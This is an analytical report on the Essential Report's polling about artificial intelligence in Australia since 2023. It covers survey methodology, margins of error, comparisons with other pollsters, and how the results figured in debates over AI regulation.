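# The Essential Report's polling on artificial intelligence in Australia since 2023

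## What is the Essential Report, and how is each poll made?

The Essential Report is an Australian opinion poll on politics and social issues. Essential Research, part of Essential Media Communications, surveys a little over 1,000 adults online for each round. Guardian Australia reports the results as the Guardian Essential poll. One example is *Guardian Essential poll* (2025), an August article that covered Palestine, the four-day week and the regulation of AI. Most of each questionnaire concerns elections, party leaders and current news. Since 2023, some rounds have also included questions about who uses ChatGPT and similar AI tools, whether people see more risk or more opportunity in AI, and what the government should do about it. Pollsters call each round a wave, and a wave is easiest to identify by its publication date.

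Essential also works for paying clients. The poll's home page, Essential Research's *The Essential Report* (2025), lists large client surveys on housing, household energy and early learning, and offers to sell questions in the poll itself. The firm has political ties too. Its executive director, Peter Lewis, writes Guardian columns that draw on the results. His column of 30 June, *How can Australians make sure AI delivers on its hype?* (Lewis, 2025), argues for giving workers a say over AI. He signs it as the head of "a progressive strategic communications and research company". According to the same note, Essential did research for Labor, the governing centre-left party, at the last election, and does qualitative research for Guardian Australia, which makes the poll's publisher a client as well.

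Essential chooses the questions, and one of its directors has public views on AI policy. Such views can influence a poll's topics and wording much more easily than its calculations, though this does not mean the results are wrong. Readers have some protection because Essential publishes the text of its questions and the details of every sample, and says it complies with the standards of the Australian Polling Council, an industry body. Its disclosure sheets list the client for the whole poll as "n/a" and name no buyer for any single question, so readers cannot check whether anyone paid for a particular one.

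### From panel to published figure

According to Essential Research's *Methodology*, staff at Essential Media Communications start each wave by discussing what is topical and writing a set of questions. They repeat some of these, called trend questions, in the same words to measure change over time. Others are one-off questions.

The respondents come from an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Such panels sometimes have a million or more members, who answer questionnaires for many unrelated studies, as Callegaro and colleagues explain in *Online Panel Research* (2014). A panel company supplies Essential with the sample. Participants receive an incentive and fill in the questionnaire without an interviewer.

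Essential first asks respondents for their gender, age, area and postcode, and excludes anyone under 18. It sets quotas for age, gender and location, aiming for a fixed number of people in each group instead of taking whoever answers first. Since June 2023, ordinary waves have had between 1,001 and 1,206 respondents, and four larger waves have had about 2,250 each. The target population is all adult residents. Essential leaves those who cannot vote out of its voting figures but includes them in the overall results on AI.

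Voting questions come next, then approval of the party leaders, then the topics of the day. Questions on AI usually come late in the survey. In the wave of 28 July 2026, respondents reached two questions about data centres after a long block on the health system. In December 2025, they rated their concern about four possible effects of AI on children immediately after doing the same for the Santa Claus tradition, and both lists included the idea that "good things appear by magic". Essential shuffles the statements within most lists, which evens out any advantage of coming first. But it keeps most questions in a fixed order, so an earlier topic can still affect the answers to a later one.

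Once fieldwork closes, Essential weights the answers, counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches the population on known traits. These traits are now age, gender, location, education and vote at the May 2025 federal election, and the targets come from the Australian Bureau of Statistics and the Australian Electoral Commission. Essential uses two standard techniques, rim weighting and cell weighting. Rim weighting adjusts the sample to match the population one trait at a time, for example by age, then gender, then location. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the one before, so the software repeats the cycle until every trait matches at once. Cell weighting adjusts for combinations of traits, such as women of a certain age in a certain state.

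Essential then publishes the overall result, usually split by gender, age and voting intention (or previous vote, as in May 2025). A few questions have fewer splits. For example, the December 2025 question on AI's effects is not split by vote in the online archive.

### How precise is a single wave?

Weighting makes a poll less precise. When some answers count for more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer people, so chance affects it more. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, the size of an unweighted random sample that would be equally precise. For the wave of 13 June 2023, 1,123 people took part and the effective sample size was 961, or 86% of the actual sample. Pollsters call that percentage the weighting efficiency.

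The margin of error follows from the effective sample:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ effective sample size)

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, for a result of 50%, where chance variation is greatest. The 1.96 makes the range wide enough to include the true figure in 95% of random samples. For June 2023, the margin is 1.96 × 0.5 ÷ √961 = 0.0316, or ±3.2 percentage points. If weighting had not reduced precision, the sample of 1,123 people would have given a margin of ±2.9 points. Results far from 50% have smaller margins, such as about ±2.5 points for an answer that 20% of people chose in that wave.

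Most of the interesting claims about public opinion on AI concern differences between figures, which are less certain than the figures themselves. If two waves each have a margin of error of 3.2 points, the margin on the change between them is √(3.2² + 3.2²), or about 4.5 points. Sampling error alone could therefore explain a rise from 50% to 54%, but almost certainly not a rise from 50% to 60%.

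Splits are even less precise. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a group that makes up a quarter of respondents has twice the margin of the whole sample, or about ±6.3 points in June 2023. A comparison of two groups that size, such as two age bands, has a margin of about 9 points. A comparison of men and women, who are each roughly half the sample, has a margin of a little over 6. Someone who looks through a dozen splits for a large gap will sometimes find one produced by chance.

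### What the margin leaves out

These margin-of-error calculations assume a random sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection, but Essential's panel members chose to join. Researchscape, a polling company that also combines quotas with rim weighting, takes the strict view that a theoretical margin of sampling error does not apply to samples of this kind. Essential publishes one anyway, as many pollsters do, and it is still useful because the real uncertainty is at least that large.

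A made-up example shows why a bigger sample would not help. Suppose that 40% of Australians use AI tools, but that 50% of panel members do, at every age and level of education. Weighting only changes how much each group counts, so the result would stay at 50%. A sample of 100,000 would also give 50%, with a margin of error of ±0.3 points. Such a gap is plausible because people who answer online surveys for a reward are by definition comfortable with the internet. They may well have taken up chatbots sooner than their neighbours, but there is no way to measure how much sooner from the poll alone.

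Essential's voting figures, at least, can be checked against an election every three years. After the federal election of May 2022, Essential Research's *Essential Report Post-Election Methodology Review* (2022) found that its estimate of the two-party contest had been close, but that it had put both major parties too high on first-preference votes and independents too low. The error came from weighting by party identification, meaning the party that people feel they belong to, which Essential had assumed was stable over time. By 2022 fewer Australians identified with a particular party, so the weights pushed the major parties' figures up and everyone else's down. The last wave before the election had 1,599 respondents and a margin of error of ±2.6 points, which did not reflect the weighting problem. Essential replaced party identification with past vote, and moved that question from the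 end of the survey to the beginning.

The AI questions in the table below were all asked after that repair. But no election result can be used to check the answers, so a similar fault in them could go unnoticed for years.

### What has changed since 2023

Three later changes matter for anyone who wants to compare one AI result with another.

The first AI questions in the table, from June 2023, predate the use of education in the weights. The date of that change is slightly unclear. An earlier version of Essential Research's *Methodology* puts it at the late October 2023 poll, yet Essential Research's *Essential Report Omnibus Poll*, the disclosure sheet for 4 February 2025, has a list of weighting variables without education. The efficiency figures favour the earlier date. They averaged 87% over the 20 waves from January to mid-October 2023 and 82% over the next 30, up to that same February,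 and an extra weighting variable tends to have just this effect. Probably the sheet was out of date. Education plausibly matters for AI, since graduates are more likely to have desk jobs where chatbots are useful. If the 2023 sample held too many graduates, some of the apparent change since then comes from the new weights. (Essential also updated the past-vote target from the 2022 election to the 2025 one, which should matter less here.)

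The panel supplier has changed twice. Essential Research's old page *About this poll* lists Qualtrics as the supplier when Essential still weighted by party identification, and Qualtrics was still the supplier in February 2025. By December 2025 the supplier was QuestionPro, according to Essential Research's *Essential Report Omnibus Poll* for that month, and by July 2026 it was PureProfile, according to the latest edition of the same sheet. Each company recruits and rewards people in its own way, so a shift in opinion between a 2023 wave and one from December 2025 may partly reflect a different pool of people. Only running both panels in parallel could separate that effect from a real change in opinion. In July 2026, efficiency fell to 76%, the lowest for any ordinary national wave in the published list, which begins in May 2021. The raw sample therefore needed unusually heavy correction.

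The poll also became less frequent. Essential published 24 waves in 2024, about one a fortnight outside the summer break. It published nothing between the waves of 13 May and 30 July 2025, and has since published roughly one a month, although its methodology page still has the word "fortnightly". The newer waves are slightly smaller, mostly between 1,000 and 1,070 people, and fieldwork usually runs for six days instead of five. These changes don't bias the answers, but they leave fewer points from which to draw a trend and make it harder to tell a lasting change from a reaction to one week's news.

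### The waves that asked about AI

The table combines the published questionnaires with two Essential Research topic pages in the online archive, *AI* and *Technology*. It includes waves in which AI was only one item in a longer list. The archive gives only the month of each wave, so the two June 2024 waves share a row.

| Wave | Sample | Margin (points) | Subject of the AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|
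| 13 June 2023 | 1,123 | ±3.2 | Impact of AI; regulation; a ban on high-risk AI (uses judged likely to do serious harm) |
| 4 or 18 June 2024 | 1,160 or 1,181 | ±3.1 or ±3.2 | AI in businesses; impact of large technology companies; better party on a list of issues |
| 13 May 2025 | 1,137 | ±3.1 | Opportunities and risks; AI in the workplace |
| 27 August 2025 | 1,034 | ±3.3 | AI and copyright law; regulation in different areas |
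| 26 November 2025 | 1,020 | ±3.3 | Use of generative AI (tools that produce text, images, sound or video on request); AI development; existential threats |
| 10 December 2025 | 1,030 | ±3.2 | Effects of AI on children; optimism about its safe and fair introduction |
| 25 February 2026 | 1,002 | ±3.5 | More regulation of big tech and AI corporations |
| 28 July 2026 | 1,060 | ±3.4 | Technology change and AI as a political issue; government performance on it; local data centres |

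The margins are those that Essential published. For July 2026 the formula gives ±3.5, a trivial difference.

This list is incomplete. Essential has filed other questions from June 2024 or earlier under its AI label, and the waves of March to June 2026 may also have included some. The waves of 4 February 2025 and January 2026 had no questions on AI. Essential Research's *Essential Report Disclosure Statement Full Questionnaire* (2026), for the January wave, consists largely of questions on the Bondi Beach terrorist attack, racism and Australia Day. Essential Research's *Essential Report Omnibus Poll* for February 2026 has one AI item, which is among eight policies that respondents could support or oppose.

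Few of these subjects recur in the same form. Of the ten most recent questions on the archive's AI page, only the May 2025 question on opportunities and risks has a trend view.

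## Do Australians who use AI more also trust it more?

Essential splits its published results by gender, age and vote, but not by AI use, so they don't directly show whether people who use AI more also trust it more. Other Australian surveys suggest that groups who use AI less, such as older people, tend to worry about it more. Women are an exception, because they are about as likely as men to use AI but more sceptical of it. Trust is also different from worry, and many Australians regularly use AI even though trust in it is low.

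### Is AI a risk or an opportunity?

Essential's main question on attitudes to AI is whether respondents see its introduction "into workplaces, society and everyday life" as more of a risk or more of an opportunity. The latest results in Essential Research's archive are dated May 2025. Essential had not repeated the question by February 2026 and left it out of the July 2026 wave.

The archive displays the answers as interactive charts, with no percentages in the text, so the comparison below omits the results of each wave, including those for men, women and age groups. The table instead shows how large a change between two waves would have to be before chance became an unlikely explanation. It assumes that both waves are as precise as the one Essential Research ran from 26 to 30 June 2024, a fairly typical wave with 1,141 participants and an effective sample size of 948. It also assumes results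 near 50%, equal numbers of men and women, and three age bands of equal size.

| Group | Margin in one wave (points) | Margin on a change between two waves (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | ±3.2 | ±4.5 |
| Men only, or women only | ±4.5 | ±6.4 |
| One of three age bands | ±5.5 | ±7.8 |

So a rise of 6 points would be meaningful for the whole sample but could easily be chance among people aged 18 to 34.

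The change of panel supplier probably does not affect this question. Essential Research already listed QuestionPro as its supplier for the wave of 30 July 2025, so it most likely switched during the break after the May wave. If so, the May 2025 answers came from the same supplier as the earlier ones.

### Other polls show growing worry

Two other pollsters have repeated a similar question and published the percentages. The Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, first asked about AI in 2024. Respondents chose whether its potential benefits or its potential risks to society were greater. According to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), the share who chose the risks rose by 12 points in two years, while the share who chose the benefits fell from 45% to 34%. In November, Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026)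 reported a newer Lowy figure that was one point higher.

The market research company Roy Morgan asks people more bluntly whether AI creates more problems than it solves or solves more than it creates. Its *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) is based on a text-message survey of 3,543 adults in early October of that year. The share who said AI creates more problems than it solves was up 8 points since 2023.

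| Poll | Answer | Earlier result | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowy Institute | Risks outweigh benefits | 52% (2024) | 64% (March 2026); 65% (reported November 2026) |
| Roy Morgan | AI creates more problems than it solves | 57% (2023) | 65% (October 2025) |

The two large rises are very unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each sample had only 1,000 people, the margin of error on a change between polls would be about 4.4 points before allowing for weighting. The one-point rise during 2026 is well within that margin, so the Lowy figures are consistent with worry having levelled off since March.

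These polls are better evidence of direction than of level. Roy Morgan's two answers add up to 100%, so everyone in the published result chose a side, including people with mixed views of AI. A small difference in wording can change which side many of them choose. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the difference between a 2024 Lowy figure and a 2025 Essential figure as a trend.

### How many people use AI?

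Essential asked about use of generative AI in November 2025. The question has no trend view, so nothing shows that it repeats any earlier question about ChatGPT, and the panel supplier had changed by then. The percentages are again only in the charts.

Estimates of AI use depend on whether a poll asks about one product or any AI tool. Roy Morgan estimates that 10.5 million Australians use ChatGPT in an average four weeks, compared with 5 million for Google Gemini and 4 million for Microsoft Copilot. Roy Morgan's *AI usage shows an even gender split* (2026) puts the number who use any AI tool at about 13.5 million. If the two estimates cover roughly the same months, a pollster who asked about ChatGPT one year and AI tools the next would record a rise of more than a quarter even if nobody had changed their habits.

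The word "use" is also ambiguous. Hegarty, McCosker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Australia is facing an 'AI divide', new national survey shows* that companies have built generative AI into existing products such as Google Search. Someone who reads an AI summary above their search results may or may not count that as using AI.

Surveys can seem to contradict each other when they define AI use differently. The Australian National University (ANU) surveyed more than 3,500 adults in late 2025, in partnership with Google, which sells AI tools. Its report, *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026), put the share who had used generative AI at 48.6%. But an earlier study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), found that half of Australians use AI regularly.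 Regular users can't outnumber people who have ever used something, so the two surveys must differ in what they count or whom they reached. AI is a broader category than generative AI, which may explain much of the gap.

Use has almost certainly grown since 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. But these surveys don't show by how much.

### Did concern rise because more people used AI?

In his June 2025 column, Lewis claimed that concern about AI had risen as more people used it. This is plausible as a description of two national trends, and the Lowy and Roy Morgan results support the part about concern. But the national totals can't show whether people became worried because they tried these tools.

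These totals don't even show whether users are more worried than non-users. In surveys from late 2025, ANU found that 48.6% of adults used AI, and Roy Morgan found that 65% thought AI creates more problems than it solves. The two percentages add up to 113.6%, so at least 13.6% of adults must belong to both groups. If the overlap is that small, 28% of users and all non-users hold the negative view. If it is as large as possible, all users and 32% of non-users hold it. The totals are consistent with both cases and everything in between.

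Splitting the answers by use would answer that question, and Essential already has the data for one such split. In November 2025 it asked the same 1,020 people about using generative AI and about threats to humanity, and found that 67% were concerned about self-aware AI. Essential could publish that result separately for users and non-users. The poll's margin of error of ±3.3 points implies an effective sample of about 880. If half of those people used generative AI, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 6.6 points, so a gap of 10 points would be clear but a gap of 4 could be sampling error.

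Breaking down several polls by AI use still wouldn't show that using AI changes anyone's mind, because the group of users changes as it grows. Suppose 30 people in every 100 use AI at first, and 12 of them, or 40%, are worried. Then 20 more start using it, perhaps because their employers insist, and 14 of these were already worried. Now 26 of the 50 users, or 52%, are worried. Worry among users has risen by 12 percentage points, although nobody has changed their mind. To rule this out, a pollster would have to interview the same people before and after they started using AI.

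### What groups with high and low use think

Comparing groups is a weaker test. The clearest pattern is by age. Roy Morgan found that 74% of people aged 25 to 34 use AI tools in an average four weeks, compared with 72% of those aged 35 to 49, 50% of those aged 50 to 64, and 31% of those aged 65 and over. It also found, in both 2023 and 2025, that older people are more sceptical of AI. ANU's *AI Adoption in Australia* similarly found, within a single survey, that older and less educated people reported both lower use and greater concern.

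If Lewis meant that using AI makes people more worried about it, we would expect the opposite pattern. But age and education affect many other things, including people's work and their attitudes to new technology in general. A retired person may be wary of AI for reasons unrelated to never having tried a chatbot.

Almost as many women as men use AI in Australia (6.7 million and 6.8 million, according to Roy Morgan), but women were more likely than men to think that it creates more problems than it solves. If familiarity were the main thing that reduced worry, this gap should be small or absent. Perhaps women use AI less often or for different purposes, which a count of users wouldn't show. Other things probably matter more than use, such as which jobs people expect AI to affect.

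The Lowy Institute reports that its 2026 pattern holds equally across age, education and income groups. Because AI use varies so much with age but the pattern does not, concern may have risen more from something common to everyone, such as news coverage, than from personal experience.

### Trust is a different question

Lewis also treated Essential's risk question as matching KPMG's finding, from a study of 47 countries, that Australians have little trust in AI. Both results are unfavourable to AI, but trust is willingness to rely on something, while perceived risk is the harm people think it might do, including to others. An accountant might rely on a chatbot to draft emails and still expect AI to put junior colleagues out of work. Another might see AI as a great opportunity for the country but check every figure it produces.

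In the KPMG study, Gillespie and colleagues found low trust and acceptance of AI in Australia, even though half of people use it regularly and 65% expect benefits from it, such as less time spent on mundane tasks. Roy Morgan found that 65% also think AI creates more problems than it solves. If both figures hold for the same population, at least 30% of adults expect benefits from AI but still think it creates more problems than it solves.

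Essential has asked little about trust. None of the ten most recent questions on its AI page has "trust" in its title. The closest is probably the December 2025 question on optimism about the safe and fair introduction of AI, which concerns how well others will manage the technology. In June 2024, Essential asked about the impact of large technology companies, but it filed the question under both social media and AI. A respondent thinking of Facebook could have answered negatively without having any view on chatbots. The results of that question are also in charts, with no percentages in the text.

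Where trust and use go together, it may be because trust leads people to use AI. ANU found that concerns about personal data and a lack of training keep some Australians from using generative AI. *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a Tech Policy Design Institute survey of more than 2,300 people, in which 70% said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place. People are poor at predicting their own behaviour, so the true effect of such rules could be much smaller. Still, if wary people avoid AI, users will appear more trusting than non-users even if using AI has no effect on trust.

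Experience could also build trust, and most users in the ANU survey said generative AI improves how they work or study. But these users probably don't include people who tried it and found it useless, and may not include people who never expected it to help.

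## Which uses and dangers of AI worry Australians most?

Of the six uses of AI that Essential asked about in June 2023, Australians were most negative about virtual personalities and most positive about medical development. The larger dangers are harder to rank. In November 2025, 67% were concerned about self-aware AI, but people can be concerned about a threat without thinking it likely or putting it ahead of others.

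### Six uses, six different answers

In its 13 June 2023 survey, Essential Research asked respondents to rate the impact of six uses of AI as positive or negative. The net score in the table is the positive share minus the negative share. The last column shows everyone else, who may have had no view or expected equal good and bad.

| Use of AI | Positive | Negative | Net score | Neither side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
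| Medical development | 60% | 14% | +46 | 26% |
| Facial recognition | 42% | 28% | +14 | 30% |
| Automating work | 40% | 32% | +8 | 28% |
| Content generators such as ChatGPT | 28% | 37% | −9 | 35% |
| Driverless cars | 28% | 43% | −15 | 29% |
| Virtual personalities | 17% | 50% | −33 | 33% |

The six net scores range over 79 points, but their average is about +2, which on its own would suggest an evenly divided public. A question about AI in general, such as Essential's on risk and opportunity, doesn't show this variation because each respondent decides which AI to think about.

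A net score has a wider margin of error than a single percentage, because someone who switches from positive to negative moves it twice. The formula is:

margin on a net score = 1.96 × √((positive + negative − net²) ÷ effective sample size)

For automating work, the margin of error is 1.96 × √((0.40 + 0.32 − 0.08²) ÷ 961), or about ±5.3 points. That use has the score closest to zero, 8 points away, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain which side was ahead on any of the six. The order of uses with similar scores is less certain. For example, content generators and driverless cars are only 6 points apart.

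Even if everyone who took neither side had opposed medical AI, supporters would still have outnumbered opponents by 60% to 40%. No other use had a lead that safe. Opinion was least settled on content generators, perhaps because ChatGPT was so new.

People may rank the uses in this order because they are more comfortable when AI helps an expert do something clearly useful than when it takes a person's place. That would explain the results for medicine, driverless cars and virtual personalities, but facial recognition fits less well. Respondents may have been thinking of unlocking their phones rather than of police cameras.

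Essential's archive has no trend view for these ratings, so they may be out of date, but newer research by others fits parts of the pattern. *AI attitudes report February 2026* (Minderoo, 2026), which the philanthropic foundation produced for an AI safety campaign, notes that many Australians see potential for AI to improve healthcare. People are much warier of personal AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports an October survey of 1,442 adults by the market research firm Conjointly, in which 26% would consider using an agent, 51% would not and 23% were unsure. Half would not let an agent do any of ten common activities without checking first. The most widely accepted activity was adding items to a shopping list, which 25% would allow.

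### Music, art and news made by AI

In August 2023, Essential asked how comfortable people were with AI-generated content. The Music's *59% Of Young Australians Comfortable With Music Being AI Generated* reported that 40% were uncomfortable with AI-generated music. Among art forms, only visual art made fewer people uncomfortable. People were least comfortable with AI-generated news, with 37% comfortable or somewhat comfortable.

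Age made a large difference. Among people aged 18 to 34, 59% were comfortable with AI-generated music, compared with 37% of those over 55. The 22-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. More than half of the younger group were also comfortable with AI-generated novels, film and television. Responses did not appear to differ by gender or vote.

The Music called these findings sobering for the Australian music industry. They are less alarming given that "comfortable" includes people who were only somewhat comfortable, and that someone can be comfortable with AI music in a café but still prefer human musicians and pay only to hear them. In the same poll, 90% wanted to know when content was AI-generated. That figure probably overstates how much people care, because saying yes takes no effort, but at least some of them presumably want to know so that they can choose something else.

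The August results also look friendlier than those from June, when more people were negative than positive about content generators, but the two polls asked different questions, so the difference doesn't show that opinion improved in two months. The June question was about the technology's impact, which could include lost jobs for writers or a flood of fake images, whereas in August respondents were asked what they themselves were happy to read, watch or hear.

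### AI at work

Automating work got a positive rating in 2023, but Xinhua reports that in a 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, 76% of Australians expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Opinion may well have soured in those three years. The two views are also compatible, because a person can be glad to hand over dull tasks and still expect employers to need fewer staff.

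According to the Essential Research archive, Essential has asked two more specific questions about work, one in June 2024 on attitudes to the use of AI in businesses and one in May 2025 on AI in the workplace. The results are again only in charts, and the text leaves out the answer options too.

The 2025 question was about how AI "will mostly be used in the workplace". In his June 2025 column, Lewis took the answers to mean that most Australians are sceptical about productivity and, when they hear the word, "see cost-cutting rather than shared benefit". His column has no percentages either, so it doesn't show how large the majority was. The wave's margin of error was ±3.1 points, so a result of 52%, for example, would not be clear evidence of a majority.

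Even a large majority would support only part of his claim. The question, as he quotes it, is about AI and does not mention productivity. The word "mostly" also makes people choose one main use, so someone who expects employers to use AI 60% for cost-cutting and 40% for shared benefit would give the same answer as someone who expects no shared benefit. Many people may be closer to the first view, since Gillespie and colleagues found that 65% of Australians expect benefits from AI. The question can therefore show that people expect cost-cutting to come first, but not that they think workers will gain nothing.

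Lewis also mentions that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear. The prediction probably didn't influence the poll, because respondents answered between 7 and 11 May and Lewis wrote on 30 June that it came in "the past few weeks".

Results split by employment status would be useful, because workers have more to lose from cost-cutting than retired people do. Essential Research asks for employment status in its recent questionnaires but has not published that split for the workplace question.

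### Self-aware AI and other threats

In November 2025, Essential asked how concerned Australians were about existential threats, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Its archive files the question under the economy, international relations, climate change and pandemics as well as AI, so the list of threats probably covered most of these. Essential's summary gives the 67% figure for self-aware AI but no figures for the other threats, so it doesn't show how AI ranked among them.

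"Self-aware" is also a narrow description of the danger, because AI could do great harm without being self-aware. A self-aware system might also be harmless. Some respondents may have been thinking of a machine that turns on its makers, while others may have found the idea of a conscious machine disturbing in itself. People who mainly fear criminals using AI tools might have said they were not concerned.

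Lewis had argued five months earlier that AI companies like to keep attention on sentient machines, which makes their products look powerful and moves discussion away from more immediate harms, especially to workers. The companies' motives are hard to test with a poll. But if talk of sentient machines had displaced worries about more immediate harms, we would expect low concern about how people use AI now, and other surveys have found high concern.

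Startup Daily (2025) reports that the National Security College at the Australian National University asked more than 12,000 people, across two surveys, to rate the seriousness of 15 threats over the next decade. In July 2025, 77% considered the use of AI to attack Australian people and businesses a major or moderate threat, the highest figure of the 15 and just above a severe economic crisis at 75%. Climate change came sixth, at 67%.

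Americans seem to have similar priorities. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of them are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said they are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others.

Essential returned to the subject with its December 2025 question about children. The archive title, "Concern for the impacts of AI", sounds general, but the questionnaire from Essential Research has only four statements to rate:

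- It burns energy and resources
- It replaces jobs with an inferior product
- It undermines creative industries
- It suggests that good things appear by magic

These statements are odd choices for a question about children, since none concerns cheating at school, harmful advice from chatbots or time spent with virtual companions. The second combines two claims, that AI replaces jobs and that its work is worse, so a parent who accepts only the first can't answer accurately. Essential may have meant the list partly as a joke, to go with the one about Santa Claus. The percentages are weak evidence about which dangers of AI worry people most.

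### Why "how concerned are you?" gets high figures

The December question asked how concerned people were about each of four statements, so a respondent could be very concerned about all of them. In a ranking with three choices, someone with four serious worries has to leave one out.

Two surveys by the polling company YouGov illustrate the difference. In the United States, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about nine possible causes of human extinction. AI came fifth, between climate change at 52% and an act of God at 42%. In Britain, YouGov asked people to choose up to three causes they thought most likely. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence as a top threat to human survival* reports that 17% chose robots or AI, up from 7% in February 2022.

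| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned (US) | Among the three most likely causes (Britain) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 66% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 29% |
| Climate change | 52% | 38% |
| AI | 42% to 52% | 17% |

All the figures are lower in the right-hand column, and the figure for AI drops the most. Some of this may reflect differences between the two countries. But AI should drop the most when people have to choose among threats, because many people worry about it somewhat and few put it first.

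The YouGov questions also measure different things. Concern depends on how bad something would be as well as how likely it is. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, describes earlier work in which it asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, although the median was about 15%. Someone who answered 1% could still reasonably be concerned.

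The questionnaire itself can add to concern by reminding people of dangers they hadn't been thinking about. Clearer Thinking, which studies reasoning and decision-making, asked participants to rate 16 worries about AI, and three-quarters of the worries had an average rating above "somewhat concerned". Participants were also more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and most of Essential's questions on dangers are about society or other people.

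When Essential Research asked about AI's impacts on children, it offered only "not concerned at all", "not that concerned", "quite concerned" and "very concerned". People with no real opinion had to choose one of these or abandon the survey. Earlier in the same questionnaire, respondents could say that they were neither optimistic nor pessimistic about the safe and fair introduction of AI. Because the answer scales differ, the two results would not be comparable even if both were about the same danger.

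In July 2026, Essential Research instead asked respondents to choose their three most important issues from a list of ten, which included the cost of living, crime and "managing technology change and AI". If everyone makes three choices, the shares add up to 300%, so the average issue gets 30% and at most four can reach the 67% that self-aware AI got in November. A result of 30% for AI would therefore be average for that list and wouldn't show that concern had halved.

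In the same wave, respondents said whether they would support or oppose a new data centre in their local area, then ranked up to three concerns about it. Data centres are buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. "General concerns about the growth of AI" was one of seven named options, alongside water supply, electricity prices, noise, property values, wildlife and construction traffic. The other six are problems that would affect respondents at home, so even people who are very worried about AI could rank it low. Opposing a data centre does not necessarily mean opposing AI either, since the question also mentions cloud storage and streaming.

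Essential could learn more by asking the same people to rate a list of dangers and then choose the worst. Their answers would show how many of the 67% consider self-aware AI a priority and how many are concerned about it only when a pollster brings it up.

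## What rules do Australians want for AI, and how have the results been used in policy debate?

Small majorities in Essential's polls have supported more AI regulation and a ban on high-risk AI, but fewer than half chose new laws when better enforcement was also an option. Essential has worded the question differently each time, so the results can't show whether demand for rules has grown. Guardian Australia and Peter Lewis have used the figures in public debate. It is much harder to show that the poll changed a government decision. In December 2025, the government dropped its main proposal for new rules.

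### June 2023: a ban on high-risk AI

Australia had no general AI law when ChatGPT appeared. According to Bird & Bird's *AI as a digital asset Australia*, the previous government had published an issues paper on AI and automated decisions in March 2022, and Labor's May 2023 budget included $41.2 million for the responsible deployment of AI. On 1 June 2023 the industry minister, Ed Husic, released a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI and raised the possibility of banning high-risk uses.

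Essential began fieldwork six days later. It found that 56% of respondents (±3.1 points) supported a ban on high-risk AI, 15% opposed one, and 29% did neither.

The result depends heavily on what people took "high-risk" to mean. In January 2024, an expert comment published by RMIT, a Melbourne university, listed tools that assess job applicants' résumés and tools that inform medical diagnoses as examples of AI with serious risks. But 60% of people in Essential's June 2023 wave rated AI in medical development positively, and 56% supported a ban on high-risk AI, so at least 16% must have done both (60 + 56 − 100 = 16). Those people probably didn't have medical uses in mind when they supported a ban.

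Essential also asked how the government should regulate AI, and 48% of respondents chose new laws, 40% chose better enforcement of existing laws, and 12% would leave it to the market. The 8-point lead for new laws is larger than its margin of error of about ±5.9 points, so new laws were probably the most popular option. Campaigners for and against an AI act could both cite these results accurately, because 88% wanted the government to use the law in some way, but 52% did not choose new laws.

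Some answers to the two questions also seem inconsistent. At least 8% of respondents supported a ban but did not choose new laws, although a ban would very likely require a new law. Some people may have assumed that existing law already allowed the government to ban dangerous products. Others may have liked the sound of both answers.

### June 2024: a "growing appetite" for regulation?

The government gave its interim response to the consultation in January 2024. It accepted that the current rules were insufficient and planned to strengthen existing laws on privacy, online safety and disinformation, and to set up an advisory body to help define high-risk AI. Bentley (2024), in *Is a light touch regulation of AI in Australia feasible?*, described the government as responding to low public trust in AI.

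That policy was under discussion in June 2024, when Guardian Australia reported a growing appetite for AI regulation. But the three questions from that month on the Essential Report archive's main AI list have no trend view, and neither do the June 2023 questions on regulation and a ban.

Even if Essential had repeated the 2023 question exactly, a rise of less than about 5 points could easily have been due to chance, and Essential had probably changed its weights in the meantime. The claim of growing appetite may be right, since other pollsters found rising worry over this period, but these questions don't provide enough evidence for it.

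In September 2024 the government went further and proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, such as testing and human oversight. It said it could introduce them by changing existing laws one by one, passing a framework law to guide those changes, or passing a single AI act for the whole economy. A Senate committee recommended a dedicated law that November. The committee's chapter *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia* (Parliament of Australia) explains that generative AI works by prediction and can produce plausible errors.

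### August 2025: more regulation of AI, but not of everything

Labor won a second term in May 2025, and Tim Ayres replaced Husic as industry minister. Husic, by then a backbencher, argued for an AI act. Ayres was less keen on new rules, as was the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, which wanted to pause work on mandatory guardrails. In the week of the government's economic roundtable, held from 19 to 21 August, the technology newsletter The Weekly Cybers (2025) described both Ayres and the commissioner as talking up AI and talking down regulation.

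Essential began its fieldwork on the second day of the roundtable. It found that 54% wanted more regulation of AI, which was only just a clear majority given the margin of error of ±3.3 points. The Guardian reported the results in the article on Palestine and the four-day week.

Half of the same respondents thought Australia had about the right amount of regulation in general, and 29% thought it had too much. Since 54% wanted more regulation of AI, at least 33% must have wanted this without thinking that Australia had too little regulation overall (54 + 50 + 29 − 100 = 33). These views are compatible, since a builder, for example, can object to planning rules and still want someone to check the software that decides whether she gets a loan.

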